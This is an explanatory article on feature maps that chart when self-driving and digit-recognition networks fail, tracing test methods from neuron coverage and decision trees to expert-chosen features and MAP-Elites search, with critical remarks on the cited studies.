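# Feature maps of failure conditions in self-driving and other vision systems

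## What a feature map of failures shows

A feature map of failures is a grid that shows the conditions under which a vision system fails. Each axis measures a property that a person can name, such as how sharply a road bends or how thick a handwritten stroke is. Developers run the system on many test inputs, put each test in the box that matches its properties, and shade each box by how often its tests failed. They use these maps mainly for deep neural networks, which learn a task from examples, because the rules a network follows are not written in its code and developers cannot find the cause of a failure by reading that code.

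*Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) includes a map for a car that has to stay in its lane. One axis is the sharpest curvature on the road, and the other is the car's average position across the lane. The dark region is where very sharp turns are combined with driving close to the edge. Published maps often have about 25 divisions on each axis. The table below has three, and its numbers are invented to show the layout.

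| | Car near the lane edge | In between | Car near the lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharp bends** | 18 of 20 failed (0.90) | 6 of 20 (0.30) | no tests |
| **Moderate bends** | 5 of 20 (0.25) | 1 of 20 (0.05) | 0 of 20 |
| **Gentle bends** | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

### Dark, grey and blank cells

The number in a cell is its misbehaviour probability, the share of the cell's tests that ended in failure. A value of 0.90 means that the car failed on nine in ten of the generated roads of that kind. This is not the chance of failing on a real road, because search programs generate most of the tests and steer them towards failure. The number also doesn't measure how often a driver would meet such a road.

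Zohdinasab and colleagues call a cell dark when its value is above 0.8, and grey otherwise. A developer who finds a dark cell knows where to collect more failing examples, and may then fine-tune the network by training it further on them. A cell that a developer selects for this purpose is a target cell. The researchers treat grey cells as combinations that the system generally handles, and aim tests at them to see whether failures still occur. But a cell in which seven out of ten tests fail is also grey, so this reading is generous, and a cell's exact shade matters more than its label.

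A blank cell holds no tests, either because nobody has tried that combination or because it cannot occur. A developer cannot tell which from the map alone. To fill the blank cell in the table, the car would have to take sharp bends while keeping to the middle of its lane, which it may be unable to do. Zohdinasab and colleagues targeted only blank cells next to a cell that already held tests, to lower the risk of trying for an impossible combination.

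Cells with very few tests can be misleading. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced these maps to neural network testing, highlighted a cell only if its value was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. At the usual 95 per cent level, a cell with five failures in five tests would not qualify, because the lower end is about 0.57, but one with eight failures in eight tests would, with a lower end of 0.68.

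### What the axes measure, and what counts as failing

Curvature and turn count are structural features: they describe the road, so a developer can compute them before any car has driven there. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the tightest turn. Turn count is the number of times the road changes direction by at least about five degrees from one segment to the next. Lateral position and variation in steering angle are behavioural features, which describe what the car does and can be measured only by running the test. Steering variation rises when the car keeps correcting its course. Experts picked the structural features by labelling example roads, and took the two behavioural ones from earlier work on driving quality.

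The lateral position axis is easy to read backwards. The 2024 paper measures distance from the lane margins, so a low value means the car is near the edge. The 2021 paper defines the same feature as distance from the centre of the lane, which would reverse the axis, yet it also describes low values as driving near the margins. The 2024 definition is evidently the one that fits the maps.

Behavioural features are also closely related to the failure itself. The car fails by leaving its lane, so a map showing that it fails when it drives near the edge partly restates the definition of failure. In 2021 Zohdinasab and colleagues found a clear dark region when they plotted lateral position against turn radius, but none when they plotted two structural features, turn count and turn radius. They suggested that behavioural features may be more useful for characterising failures, but closeness to the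 outcome would produce the same pattern. The 2024 maps do have dark cells for curvature against turn count, so road geometry alone can apparently identify some failing regions, although those maps used only the 0.8 threshold, without the confidence interval.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) defines failure, which it calls misbehaviour, as a network's outputs causing the system that contains it to break its requirements. For a digit classifier, this means a wrong label on an image that people can label with confidence. For a car, it means a chain of inaccurate predictions that leads to a violation such as leaving the lane. One poor steering prediction is not enough, since the next may correct it.

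Researchers also record how close each test came to misbehaviour, as a number called fitness. For the car, fitness is half the lane's width minus the greatest distance between the lane centre and the car's centre of mass. It is zero when the centre of mass is at the lane's edge and negative beyond it, so a car with two wheels over the line has not yet failed. For the digit classifier, fitness is the network's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any wrong digit, so it is also negative after a failure.

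### Two other pictures with similar names or uses

"Feature map" also has an older and much more common meaning. In a convolutional network, the usual kind of network for images, a feature map is a set of neurons whose joint output encodes a pattern such as a colour or a texture. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023) test networks at that level in *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, DeepFeature, looks for internal maps that small changes to the input can easily disrupt; the first layer of one small network for reading house numbers has six such maps. A feature map of failures is separate from the network, so a developer could draw one even for a system without neurons.

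A heatmap serves a related purpose by colouring the pixels of an image, or the words of a text, that most influenced the network's output. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, by Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, compares heatmaps with feature maps. A heatmap marks parts of one input, whereas a feature map describes the input as a whole and groups it with similar ones. If the network misreads a 5, a heatmap might mark a stretch of the upper stroke. A feature map might place the same image among thin, left-leaning digits and give the failure rate for that group.

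### The digit classifier and the simulated car

Most of the studies use the same two test systems. One reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. MNIST has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Zohdinasab, 2024, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, doctoral thesis). The classifier is a standard convolutional network from the Keras software library, and it labels 99.8 per cent of the test images correctly.

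The other system is a car in BeamNG, a driving simulator that models the vehicle's physics in detail, including how its body deforms. The car must keep to the right-hand lane of a two-lane asphalt road with grass on both sides. A network with the DAVE-2 design steers it. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, developed this design at the chip maker NVIDIA. They trained a network to turn the pixels from a single front-facing camera directly into steering commands, with a human driver's steering as the only training signal. In the BeamNG studies, the network instead learns to imitate the simulator's autopilot, which computes the steering geometrically from the layout of the whole road, while the network receives only camera images. The training drives covered 30 randomly generated roads in the 2021 study and 40 in the 2024 study.

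The testing papers describe DAVE-2 as three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones. NVIDIA's paper on the same family of networks, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), describes five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Either the testing papers have the numbers swapped or the tests used a variant.

Developers can test such a network offline by comparing its predictions with recorded steering angles, image by image. In simulation, the network steers the car, so each prediction changes the next image, and no recorded angle exists for a view that nobody has driven through before. Individual errors therefore mean less, as Zohdinasab points out, and developers judge the network on the whole drive. A simulated drive takes several minutes, while the digit classifier classifies an image in milliseconds.

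### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Both systems look excellent by the ordinary measure. An accuracy of 99.8 per cent on 10,000 images means about 20 errors, which are too few to outline a region when scattered over a grid of 625 cells. In 2021 Zohdinasab and colleagues generated variations on images of the digit 5. On each of their three digit maps, more than 100 cells then contained at least one misread image.

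The car in the 2024 study completed all ten of its randomly generated test roads. Its success rate was zero on a second set, which was guaranteed because that set contained only roads that had already made the car fail. Still, the result shows that the ten random roads had revealed little about how the car would perform on other kinds of roads.

An overall rate also depends on the mix of tests. The car in the table above completes 80 per cent of its 160 roads. Without the row of sharp bends, it would complete 93 per cent, even though its network would be unchanged. A developer could not tell from either figure that more than half of the failures came from a single cell.

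A list of a hundred failing roads is also of little use to a developer until it is clear what the roads have in common. *TopoMap* (De Vita and Humbatova, 2025) describes finding inputs that make a network misbehave as relatively easy, and grouping those inputs by the features that make them difficult as largely unexplored. This understates earlier work, since feature maps of failures had existed since 2021, but the paper is right that grouping is the harder part.

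### A condition is not yet a cause

A high-probability region of the map shows that failures and certain feature values occur together, but not why. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore claim too much in *DeepHyperion* when they call reading these regions "a form of root-cause analysis".

If the dark cell is the one with sharp bends and a car near the edge, the training roads may have contained too few sharp bends, the network's design may not suit the task, or its training may have stopped too early. Zohdinasab notes that the behaviour of such systems depends mostly on their training data, architecture and training settings. None of these is an axis of the map. One axis may even show an effect of the failure, since the car may be near the edge because its steering has already begun to fail. Failures in a single cell can also have several causes, which is one reason the 2024 study favours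 varied tests within a cell over many near-copies of one road.

Classifiers of wolves and huskies are a well-known example of the gap between a map's axes and the cause of failure. Such a classifier may rely on the snow in the background instead of the animal. A map with axes for ear shape and fur colour might still show a region of failures if animals with a certain look happened to appear against the wrong background. A developer who mistook the axes for the cause would collect more photographs of ears.

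Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed helps explain why a network fails. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) does this and sorts the resulting failures into two kinds. If the changed feature is irrelevant to the task, the network was relying on a spurious cue; if it is relevant, the network has not generalised well enough. This narrows the search for a cause considerably, but does not identify what in the data or training produced the weakness.

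Locating the fault inside the network or its training is a separate task, and the tools for it are far from reliable. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues compared such tools on a benchmark of faulty networks. The best, DeepFD, had an average recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.37, so it found a little over half of the faults, and most of what it flagged was wrong. These figures allow for alternative repairs that work equally well. When the researchers accepted only one specific answer for each network, no tool exceeded a recall of 0.33 or a precision of 0.21.

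### Conditions that the first driving maps held fixed

A map can reveal only conditions that vary between tests. For the 2021 driving maps, Zohdinasab and colleagues varied the shape of the road but kept the simulator set to a clear day without fog, and Zohdinasab kept that setting in the thesis. Low sun, dusk and rain therefore could not show up as failure conditions, although a network that steers from camera pixels would be expected to be sensitive to them. Other studies do test lighting, and some of them start from a system's errors and then look for a description.

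Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* that simulation tests are restricted to the operating conditions the simulator offers, and they combine simulators with generative AI to widen the range. A pale cell in one of the early maps means only that the car coped with that kind of road in clear daylight.

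## 2017 to 2020: From counting failures to describing when they occur

Before feature maps, testers of neural networks adapted code coverage, a measure from ordinary software testing. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Programmers judge tests partly by this measure because tests cannot reveal bugs in lines they never run. It is nearly useless for a neural network, since every image passes through the same lines of code and only the numbers differ. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks and reached 100 per cent code coverage every time. They proposed instead measuring the share of neurons that the tests activate.

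### Neuron coverage

A neuron is a small unit of computation inside the network, and its output is a number. Pei and colleagues call a neuron activated when this number exceeds a chosen threshold. The neuron coverage of a test set is the number of neurons that at least one test activates, divided by the number of neurons in the network. If a picture of a red car activates five neurons out of eight, coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. (The formula printed in the paper requires a neuron to pass the threshold on every test, but the text and the experiments count one test as enough.)

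Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which the same activity counts as 0.67 coverage at a threshold of 0 and 0.17 at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.75, the ten inputs that executed all the code covered less than 34 per cent of the neurons in every network Pei and colleagues tried.

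The testing tool DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an image that they all label the same way and gradually alters it so that one network loses confidence in the label while the others keep theirs. The changes also increase the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. When the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image by hand. In one case, a DAVE-2 network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

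In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied neuron coverage to three steering networks from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. They altered real road photographs in nine ways, including brightness, blur, rotation, fog and rain, and searched for combinations that activated new neurons. To recognise failures without a second network, they assumed that a little fog should not change the correct steering angle. They counted an error when the squared difference between the network's angle and the human driver's was more than five times the network's average squared difference on the unaltered photographs. They found 6,339 errors this way, and the table covers the four kinds of change that matter most here.

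| Change to the photograph | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 |

The table comes close to describing when each network fails: Rambo has trouble with fog and Chauffeur with rain. But it gives counts rather than failure rates, and the counts depend heavily on the tolerance. When Tian and colleagues allowed ten times the average error instead of five, the total for rain fell from 741 to 63, while the total for fog fell only from 4,448 to 2,801. The table also doesn't combine conditions, so a developer cannot see whether fog is worse on bends. Each test was a single photograph, so the networks were not actually steering a car.

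The useful information in the table comes from the labels on the image changes, not from neuron coverage. If new tests raise coverage from 60 to 70 per cent, the developer learns that more neurons have been active. Because neurons have no descriptive labels, the developer can't tell from this figure whether the new images were dark, tilted or rainy. The figure also doesn't show whether the network handled those images correctly.

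### Coverage and the number of failures

A coverage score could still be useful if higher scores went with more failures found, but the early evidence for this was weak. Tian and colleagues reported that coverage varied with the steering angle, but the correlation was strong for only one of three networks, Epoch (0.78), and was about −0.1 for the other two. In three experiments on digits, Pei and colleagues found fewer disagreements when the search included coverage than when it didn't (776 against 871 in the first). They argued that the failures found with coverage were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the distance between each altered image and its original, so a higher figure may only mean that the tool had altered the images more.

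Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They took two standard methods for causing errors in a network with small changes to an image, added a term that rewards higher coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They then correlated coverage with the share of images that caused errors, separately for each network, method and threshold. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In one digit suite with about 40 per cent more coverage than the originals, the network labelled 45 per cent of the images "8", apparently because images of an 8 activate many neurons to begin with.

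Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to build an effective test suite. Their results better support the weaker claim that coverage is an unreliable guide to failures. Most of the average correlations lie within 0.1 of zero, and some loss of effectiveness is unsurprising because a search that must raise coverage has less freedom to look for errors. The researchers say they do not consider coverage useless.

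Other work has found similar results. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with measures of how well a network resists small changes to its input. For neuron coverage, it found weak negative correlations or no significant ones. A variant of neuron coverage had a weak positive correlation with one robustness score on one set of images. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with natural images, in which the number of misclassified images in a test set did not correlate with the set's coverage.

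A high neuron coverage score can also be misleading, because a test set may activate most of a network's neurons by sharing the biases of the training set (*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, 2024). If the training photographs contain no dusk, tests without dusk can still score well. Researchers have nevertheless kept proposing and debating new versions of the measure. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one of the newer versions, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well such measures work for language models.

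### Decision trees that describe failing scenarios

Other researchers looked at the circumstances of each test rather than at the neurons. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) studied an automatic emergency braking system with their industrial partner, the Luxembourg company IEE. The system locates objects ahead of the car, uses a camera to decide whether one is a pedestrian, and brakes if a collision is near. They tested it in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, and described each scenario with nine variables.

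| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Precipitation | none, four levels of rain, four levels of snow |
| Fog | none, or one of five shades of grey |
| Visibility range | 30 steps, from 10 to 300 |
| Road shape | straight, curved (radius 5 to 40 m) or ramped (height 4 to 12 m) |
| Car's initial speed | 1 to 90 km/h |
| Pedestrian's initial speed | 1 to 18 km/h |
| Pedestrian's starting position | two coordinates, counted as two variables |
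| Pedestrian's direction | an angle |

The weather and road variables alone allow 11,242 valid combinations. A simulation takes 1.2 minutes on average, so running each combination once would take more than nine days, even with a single choice of speeds and positions.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues call a scenario critical if the pedestrian comes within 50 centimetres of the camera's field of view, the system detects a pedestrian with more than 50 per cent certainty, and the car still hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. This definition excludes collisions in which the system did not detect the pedestrian, where fog would probably do the most harm.

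A decision tree described the critical scenarios. The algorithm splits all the scenarios run so far by the single condition that best separates critical from harmless ones. It then splits each of the two groups in the same way, and stops before the groups become too small. One early tree started from 1,200 scenarios, 21 per cent of them critical. The first split was on road shape. On curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, 41 per cent of 564 scenarios were critical, against 2 per cent of the 636 on all other roads. Splits on the pedestrian's speed and direction then narrowed the 564 to a group of 230, of which 69 per cent were critical.

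The conditions along the path to this group describe it: a curve with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, a pedestrian moving at 7.2 km/h or more, and a direction below 218.6 degrees. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues call a final group a critical region if more than half of its scenarios are critical. The percentage of critical scenarios in a group has the same meaning as the misbehaviour probability of a cell in a feature map. But the algorithm places the borders between groups where they best separate the outcomes, whereas a map has a fixed grid.

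### How the tree steers the search

The tree also determines where to test next. The method, NSGAII-DT, combines decision trees with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm that keeps the most promising scenarios, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. The most promising scenarios here bring the pedestrian close to the field of view, with high detection certainty and a high collision speed.

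The program starts with 100 varied scenarios and runs five rounds of genetic search over the whole space. It then builds a tree from every scenario simulated so far and runs five more rounds within the limits of each critical region. It repeats these two steps, adding the new scenarios to the tree each time, until time runs out. It skips regions where at least 95 per cent of scenarios are already critical, since further tests there would add little.

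A later tree from the same system, built on 3,367 scenarios, had three critical regions, in which 83, 71 and 63 per cent of the scenarios were critical. Each region took up only 2 or 3 per cent of the space. Over 15 runs of 24 hours each, NSGAII-DT found 731 distinct critical scenarios, against 411 for the genetic algorithm alone. Between the first trees and the last, the critical regions shrank on average from 17.2 to 3.5 per cent of the space, and the share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50 to 89 per cent. The 89 per cent figure measures how well the trees fit the scenarios they were built from. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did not test the regions on new scenarios, so we don't know how well the descriptions would predict new failures.

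The researchers showed three regions to three senior engineers at IEE, one of whom had worked on the study. The engineers understood the conditions and could explain them: on a bend, a pedestrian enters the camera's view late, leaving the system little time to brake. Based on these regions, possible fixes were to add a second camera, use one with a wider view, or warn drivers to slow down on bends in residential areas. An earlier set of results had helped the researchers find an error in the system's estimate of the time to collision. They investigated because curved roads were missing from the critical regions, which looked wrong, and found that the error had caused some real collisions to count as harmless. A coverage score would probably not have prompted this discovery, because people have no intuition about which neurons should be active.

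Both published trees split only on the road's shape or the pedestrian's speed, position or direction, never on weather. This does not show that the braking system copes with rain and fog, because a scenario in which fog hid the pedestrian from the camera would not have counted as critical.

### Pairs on either side of the border

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. Together the pairs trace the "frontier of behaviours", where the system starts to fail. The system is good enough if the failing inputs are digits that no person could read or roads that no engineer would build, but not if they look ordinary.

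DeepJanus alters a model of the input instead of its pixels. It represents a digit as a set of smooth curves and a road as a line through control points, and moves one point at a time. Each pair starts as two copies of an input that the system handles correctly, one of them slightly altered. An input's fitness is negative if the system fails on it, so the search multiplies the two fitness values and gets a negative product only when the pair straddles the frontier, with one input passing and the other failing.

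A second score rewards pairs that have similar members and are far from the pairs already in the archive, which becomes the final output. When a new pair on the frontier closely resembles an archived one, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose members are more similar. The archive therefore spreads along the frontier instead of filling up with copies of one failure.

Riccio and Tonella tested a good and a poor version of each system. The poor driving network was trained on a single wavy road, and 56 of its 229 failing frontier roads met the American guideline for the minimum radius of a bend, which is about 14 metres at the speed driven. The good network was trained on 30 varied roads, and only 1 of its 142 failing frontier roads met the guideline, by about 11 centimetres.

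The digit results are less reassuring, because most of the good classifier's frontier failures were still legible. People correctly read 69 of the 90 images it had misclassified, compared with 82 of 90 for the poor classifier, although they were much less confident about the good classifier's images.

DeepJanus outputs a collection of pairs and an average distance from a simple reference input, such as a straight road. Developers can use this output to judge the system as a whole or compare two versions, but it doesn't identify the conditions under which either version fails. A developer with 142 pairs of roads still has to guess whether the system fails because of sharp bends, many bends or bends in quick succession. Developers also can't calculate a failure rate for any of these conditions from the archive, because it holds only pairs at the frontier and leaves out inputs well inside the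 failing region. The archive can't show the effect of weather, because every drive took place on a clear day, as in the first driving maps.

### Two gaps

The variables in these studies were mostly settings of a simulator or an input model. Some, such as the radius of a curve, are also things a driver would notice. But a pair of starting coordinates or a direction of 218.6 degrees is hard to interpret without a drawing, and Ben Abdessalem and colleagues made drawings for their interviews. The problem is worse for DeepJanus, where moving one control point can change the sharpness, number and spacing of bends at once. People would describe a handwritten 5 as thin or slanted rather than by the coordinates of its control points, but neither method measured such properties.

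The other gap is that, after its first rounds, NSGAII-DT runs new tests only in regions where failures are already the majority. In the early tree described above, about 90 of the roughly 250 critical scenarios lay outside the one critical region, and the next rounds of search would have skipped the areas around them. A region with no early failures gets no further tests unless a later tree includes it, so a developer cannot tell whether it is safe or just undertested. Feature maps give such regions their own cells, and the search that fills the maps, adapted from an algorithm called MAP-Elites, looks for a good test for each cell whether or not earlier tests failed nearby.

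## 2021: How experts chose and measured the features

Before a program can place a digit on a map by thickness or slant, someone must choose those properties and write a formula for each. Zohdinasab and colleagues proposed two steps for this in *DeepHyperion*. In the first, open coding, people look through example inputs, name the ways they differ and rate each example. The term comes from qualitative research, where analysts label material without a fixed list of categories. In the second step, metric identification, the researchers look for formulas that reproduce those ratings.

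### Labelling digits and roads

The raters, whom the researchers call assessors, worked in a web application that showed one digit or road at a time. They typed the name of a feature and a value, usually on a five-level scale, such as from −2 for a very thin stroke to +2 for a very thick one. They could reuse labels from a shared list or add new ones. The application showed roads from above, with small triangles marking the field of view of a car in the middle of the road.

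In a pilot, three assessors labelled 30 random images from MNIST, and four assessors labelled 40 randomly generated roads. Each assessor received 20 inputs, so two people rated each one. The assessors then met, agreed on what each feature meant, and discussed any input on which the two ratings differed by more than one level. If the two raters could not agree, the others decided. After the pilot, the group rated another 600 digits and 400 roads, with one person per input.

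Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) put the labelling time at up to a minute per image in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, an extended version of the same paper. At that rate, labelling the digits took at most 11 hours of work in total, and labelling the roads took at most 8.

The assessors proposed four features for digits and three for roads. Nobody used rotation, one of the digit features, as a label during the pilot. It came up only at the meeting, but it later became an axis on two of the three digit maps. All seven features describe the input, although the procedure also allows behavioural features.

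### Finding a formula for each feature

The researchers designed several candidate formulas for each feature and applied them to all the labelled inputs, 630 digits and 440 roads. They kept the formula whose results correlated best with the ratings, provided that the correlation was statistically significant. A correlation of 1 means that the results and the ratings rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

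| Feature | Formula | Agreement in the pilot (%) | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit boldness | Number of pixels brighter than 127, on a scale from 0 to 255 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Digit discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 100 | 0.90 |
| Digit rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to all pixels that are not black | not measured | 0.43 |
| Digit smoothness | Average angle of the curves that make up the digit | 66 | 0.05 |
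| Road smoothness | Radius of the tightest turn | 95.8 | 0.58 |
| Road complexity | Number of changes of direction above 5 degrees | 87.5 | 0.63 |
| Road orientation | Number of 10-degree sectors, out of 36, that the road's directions cover | 89.5 | 0.66 |

Two raters counted as agreeing if their ratings were at most one level apart. This is a lenient standard, since two people picking among five levels at random would meet it 52 per cent of the time. The significance test is also lenient, because with 630 images a correlation of about 0.08 would pass. The size of each correlation therefore matters much more than the fact that six of the seven formulas passed.

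The boldness formula works because MNIST digits are white on black, so the light pixels are the stroke. But the count depends on the stroke's length as well as its thickness, so an 8 has more light pixels than a 1 drawn with the same pen. This probably explains part of the gap between 0.67 and a perfect match.

Digit smoothness met neither criterion. The two ratings were more than one level apart on about a third of the pilot images, and the best candidate formula had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ratings, which could easily be chance. At the meeting, the assessors had agreed to judge smoothness mainly by whether a digit had sharp angles. An average captures this poorly, because one sharp corner barely changes it when the rest of the digit is rounded. Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped the feature, so their digit maps can't show whether the classifier has trouble with angular handwriting.

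Smoothness worked better for roads, perhaps because the formula uses an extreme value instead of an average. The program draws a circle through every three consecutive points on the road and keeps the smallest radius. A single sharp turn can therefore determine the score, even if the rest of the road is smooth. Zohdinasab and colleagues describe one of their example roads as "smooth but includes a very sharp turn", and the formula would rank that road among the least smooth.

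In the extended version, Zohdinasab and colleagues replaced the radius with its inverse, curvature. The correlation hardly changed in strength (−0.60, negative because high curvature means low smoothness), but the layout of the map changed. Suppose an axis has 25 equal cells and covers radii up to 200 metres. Sharp bends of 10 and 20 metres are then about one cell apart, while gentle ones of 100 and 200 metres are about 12 cells apart. A curvature axis reverses this spacing, so the map shows more detail for sharp bends, where the car is more likely to fail.

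The complexity formula does not account for how sharp a turn is, so a six-degree turn adds as much to the count as a hairpin. Orientation had the best correlation of the three road features, but neither version of the paper used it as an axis in its experiments.

### How far to trust the rotation axis

Rotation has the weakest formula of the six that the researchers kept. Its correlation of 0.43 means that the slope accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the ratings (0.43 squared), compared with 81 per cent for discontinuity. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the formula and the assessors would agree on which of two random digits leans further to the right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The equivalent figure for discontinuity is 86 per cent.

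The shape of the digits may be part of the problem. An upright 7 has a diagonal stroke that tilts the fitted line, and a round 0 gives the line no clear direction. The ratings may also have been inconsistent, but the pilot can't show this because rotation was added too late. The extended version lists 100 per cent agreement for rotation, with a note that all the assessors agreed on what the feature meant, but they could still have rated the same digit differently.

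Differences in shape should matter less on the published digit maps, which contain only variations of the digit 5. But the researchers calculated the correlation on a mixture of digits, so it doesn't show how well the formula orders the 5s.

Zohdinasab and colleagues read one of these maps as showing that thin digits leaning to the left are very likely to cause errors. The axis measures lean well enough to suggest this, but a developer should look at the images in the dark cells before acting on it, and should not give much weight to a difference between neighbouring columns. The axis labels are hard to interpret. In the extended version they run from −181 to 182, which can't be degrees from the vertical, because a line can lean at most 90 degrees either way.

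### Steering variation and lateral position

The two behavioural features came from a separate study with many more raters, *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021). Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella collected 126 measures of driving quality from earlier research, most of it on human drivers, and tested 26 of them on a simulated car. Sixty-three people watched videos of 10 to 15 seconds in which either a DAVE-2 network or a deliberately damaged copy drove the car, and rated the driving on a five-level scale from very low to excellent.

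Mean lateral position is the average distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane. Its correlation with the ratings was −0.64, the strongest of the 26, meaning that people tended to rate the driving worse the further the car strayed. Steering variation, the standard deviation of the steering angle, had a correlation of only −0.23. When Jahangirova and colleagues analysed their three tracks separately, this correlation was significant on just one. This is not very surprising, since even a perfect driver has to vary the steering angle on a winding road.

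The extended version of *DeepHyperion* presents steering variation as a measure of passenger comfort and mean lateral position as a measure of safety. The ratings don't confirm either label, because the participants judged overall driving quality. They also watched driving in a different simulator, Udacity's. Jahangirova and colleagues rate the agreement among the participants as no better than "fair".

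The definition of lateral position that conflicts with the 2021 maps comes from Jahangirova and colleagues, who treat a low value as good, and Zohdinasab repeats it in the thesis. The maps in the extended version confirm that low values mean driving near the margin. Their lateral position axis runs from 145 to 199, which makes much more sense as centimetres from the margin than as centimetres from the lane centre. In a lane about four metres wide, a car in the exact centre is 200 centimetres from the margin, so 199 is nearly perfect and 145 is about half a metre off. If the values were distances from the centre, the car would have been about a metre and a half or more off-centre, on average, even on the roads it completed. The text of the extended version also describes the feature in terms of closeness to the margins. The axis is thus the average, over the whole drive, of the same distance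 whose minimum is the fitness, so a dark region at its low end partly restates the failure.

Not all later studies kept this direction. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) measures driving quality by the largest distance from the lane centre and gives each cell the average for its tests, so a low value is good. Comparing driving maps from different papers therefore requires checking whether high or low values are good in each.

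### What the procedure can miss

The correlations for the seven structural features measure how closely the formulas match the ratings of three or four people, the paper's authors, who also proposed the features and designed the formulas. They picked the best formula using the same inputs for which they report its correlation, which makes the figures slightly too favourable. The extended version describes the assessors as experts on testing deep learning systems, but this does not make them experts on handwriting or road design. Outsiders would probably agree about which strokes are bold, but it is less certain that they would agree about how complex a road is. Zohdinasab and colleagues call for further studies with domain experts, including practitioners from industry.

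A more basic problem is that a feature nobody thinks of never becomes an axis. If failures depend on such a feature, they may be scattered across the map without forming a dark region. People can easily overlook even an obvious property, as with rotation. The assessors were also unlikely to notice conditions such as lighting, because they labelled road plans instead of camera images.

Open coding doesn't check whether a feature is related to failure, either. A formula can match people's ratings well and still produce a map with no dark region, as happened with turn count and turn radius in 2021.

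The procedure is also much easier to apply to simple inputs. Counting light pixels measures the thickness of a stroke only because an MNIST image contains nothing else. In a street photograph, the same count would mostly reflect the sky and the weather. People can easily judge whether a parked van partly hides a pedestrian, but it is hard to write a short formula that does the same. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that defining features and formulas can be challenging for complex inputs. Zohdinasab adds in the thesis that relying on experts could limit how widely developers can use the method.

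In *TopoMap*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella likewise object that the approach takes substantial human effort and deep knowledge of the domain. The labelling was fairly quick, taking no more than 19 hours for both systems. The objection applies more to the formulas, which someone has to invent again for each new kind of input. Tools from 2024 onwards avoid this work by having networks compute the features.

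## 2021 to 2023: Filling the map by search and reading the result

Once each feature has a formula, a program can place any test on the map, but someone still has to produce the tests. Random tests tend to cluster in the common combinations and leave the edges of the map blank. For *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore adapted MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). MAP-Elites looks for the best solution in every cell of a map, rather than one best solution as an ordinary search does, which is why this kind of method is called illumination search.

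### The best robot in every cell

An engineer who wants fast robots might choose height and weight as the axes. The program starts by simulating a batch of random designs and putting each one in the cell for its height and weight. If two designs land in the same cell, the program keeps only the faster one. It then picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the design there, measures the copy's speed, height and weight, and places it by the same rule. It repeats this until time runs out.

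Robots therefore compete only with robots of about the same height and weight. The search keeps a slow, heavy robot until it finds a faster one of similar build, and meanwhile the slow robot's altered copies may land in cells that no random design would reach. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four of the best solutions in one experiment and found that the lines of descent often crossed several regions of the map.

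The program has to alter designs because it usually can't work backwards from a cell to a design that belongs there. Mouret and Clune point out that when this is possible, MAP-Elites is unnecessary, because a developer can make a design for each cell in turn. This may be possible for some road features. A programmer could probably write code that draws a road with five turns and a given tightest bend, but not code that draws a road on which the car will keep a given average distance from the lane margin.

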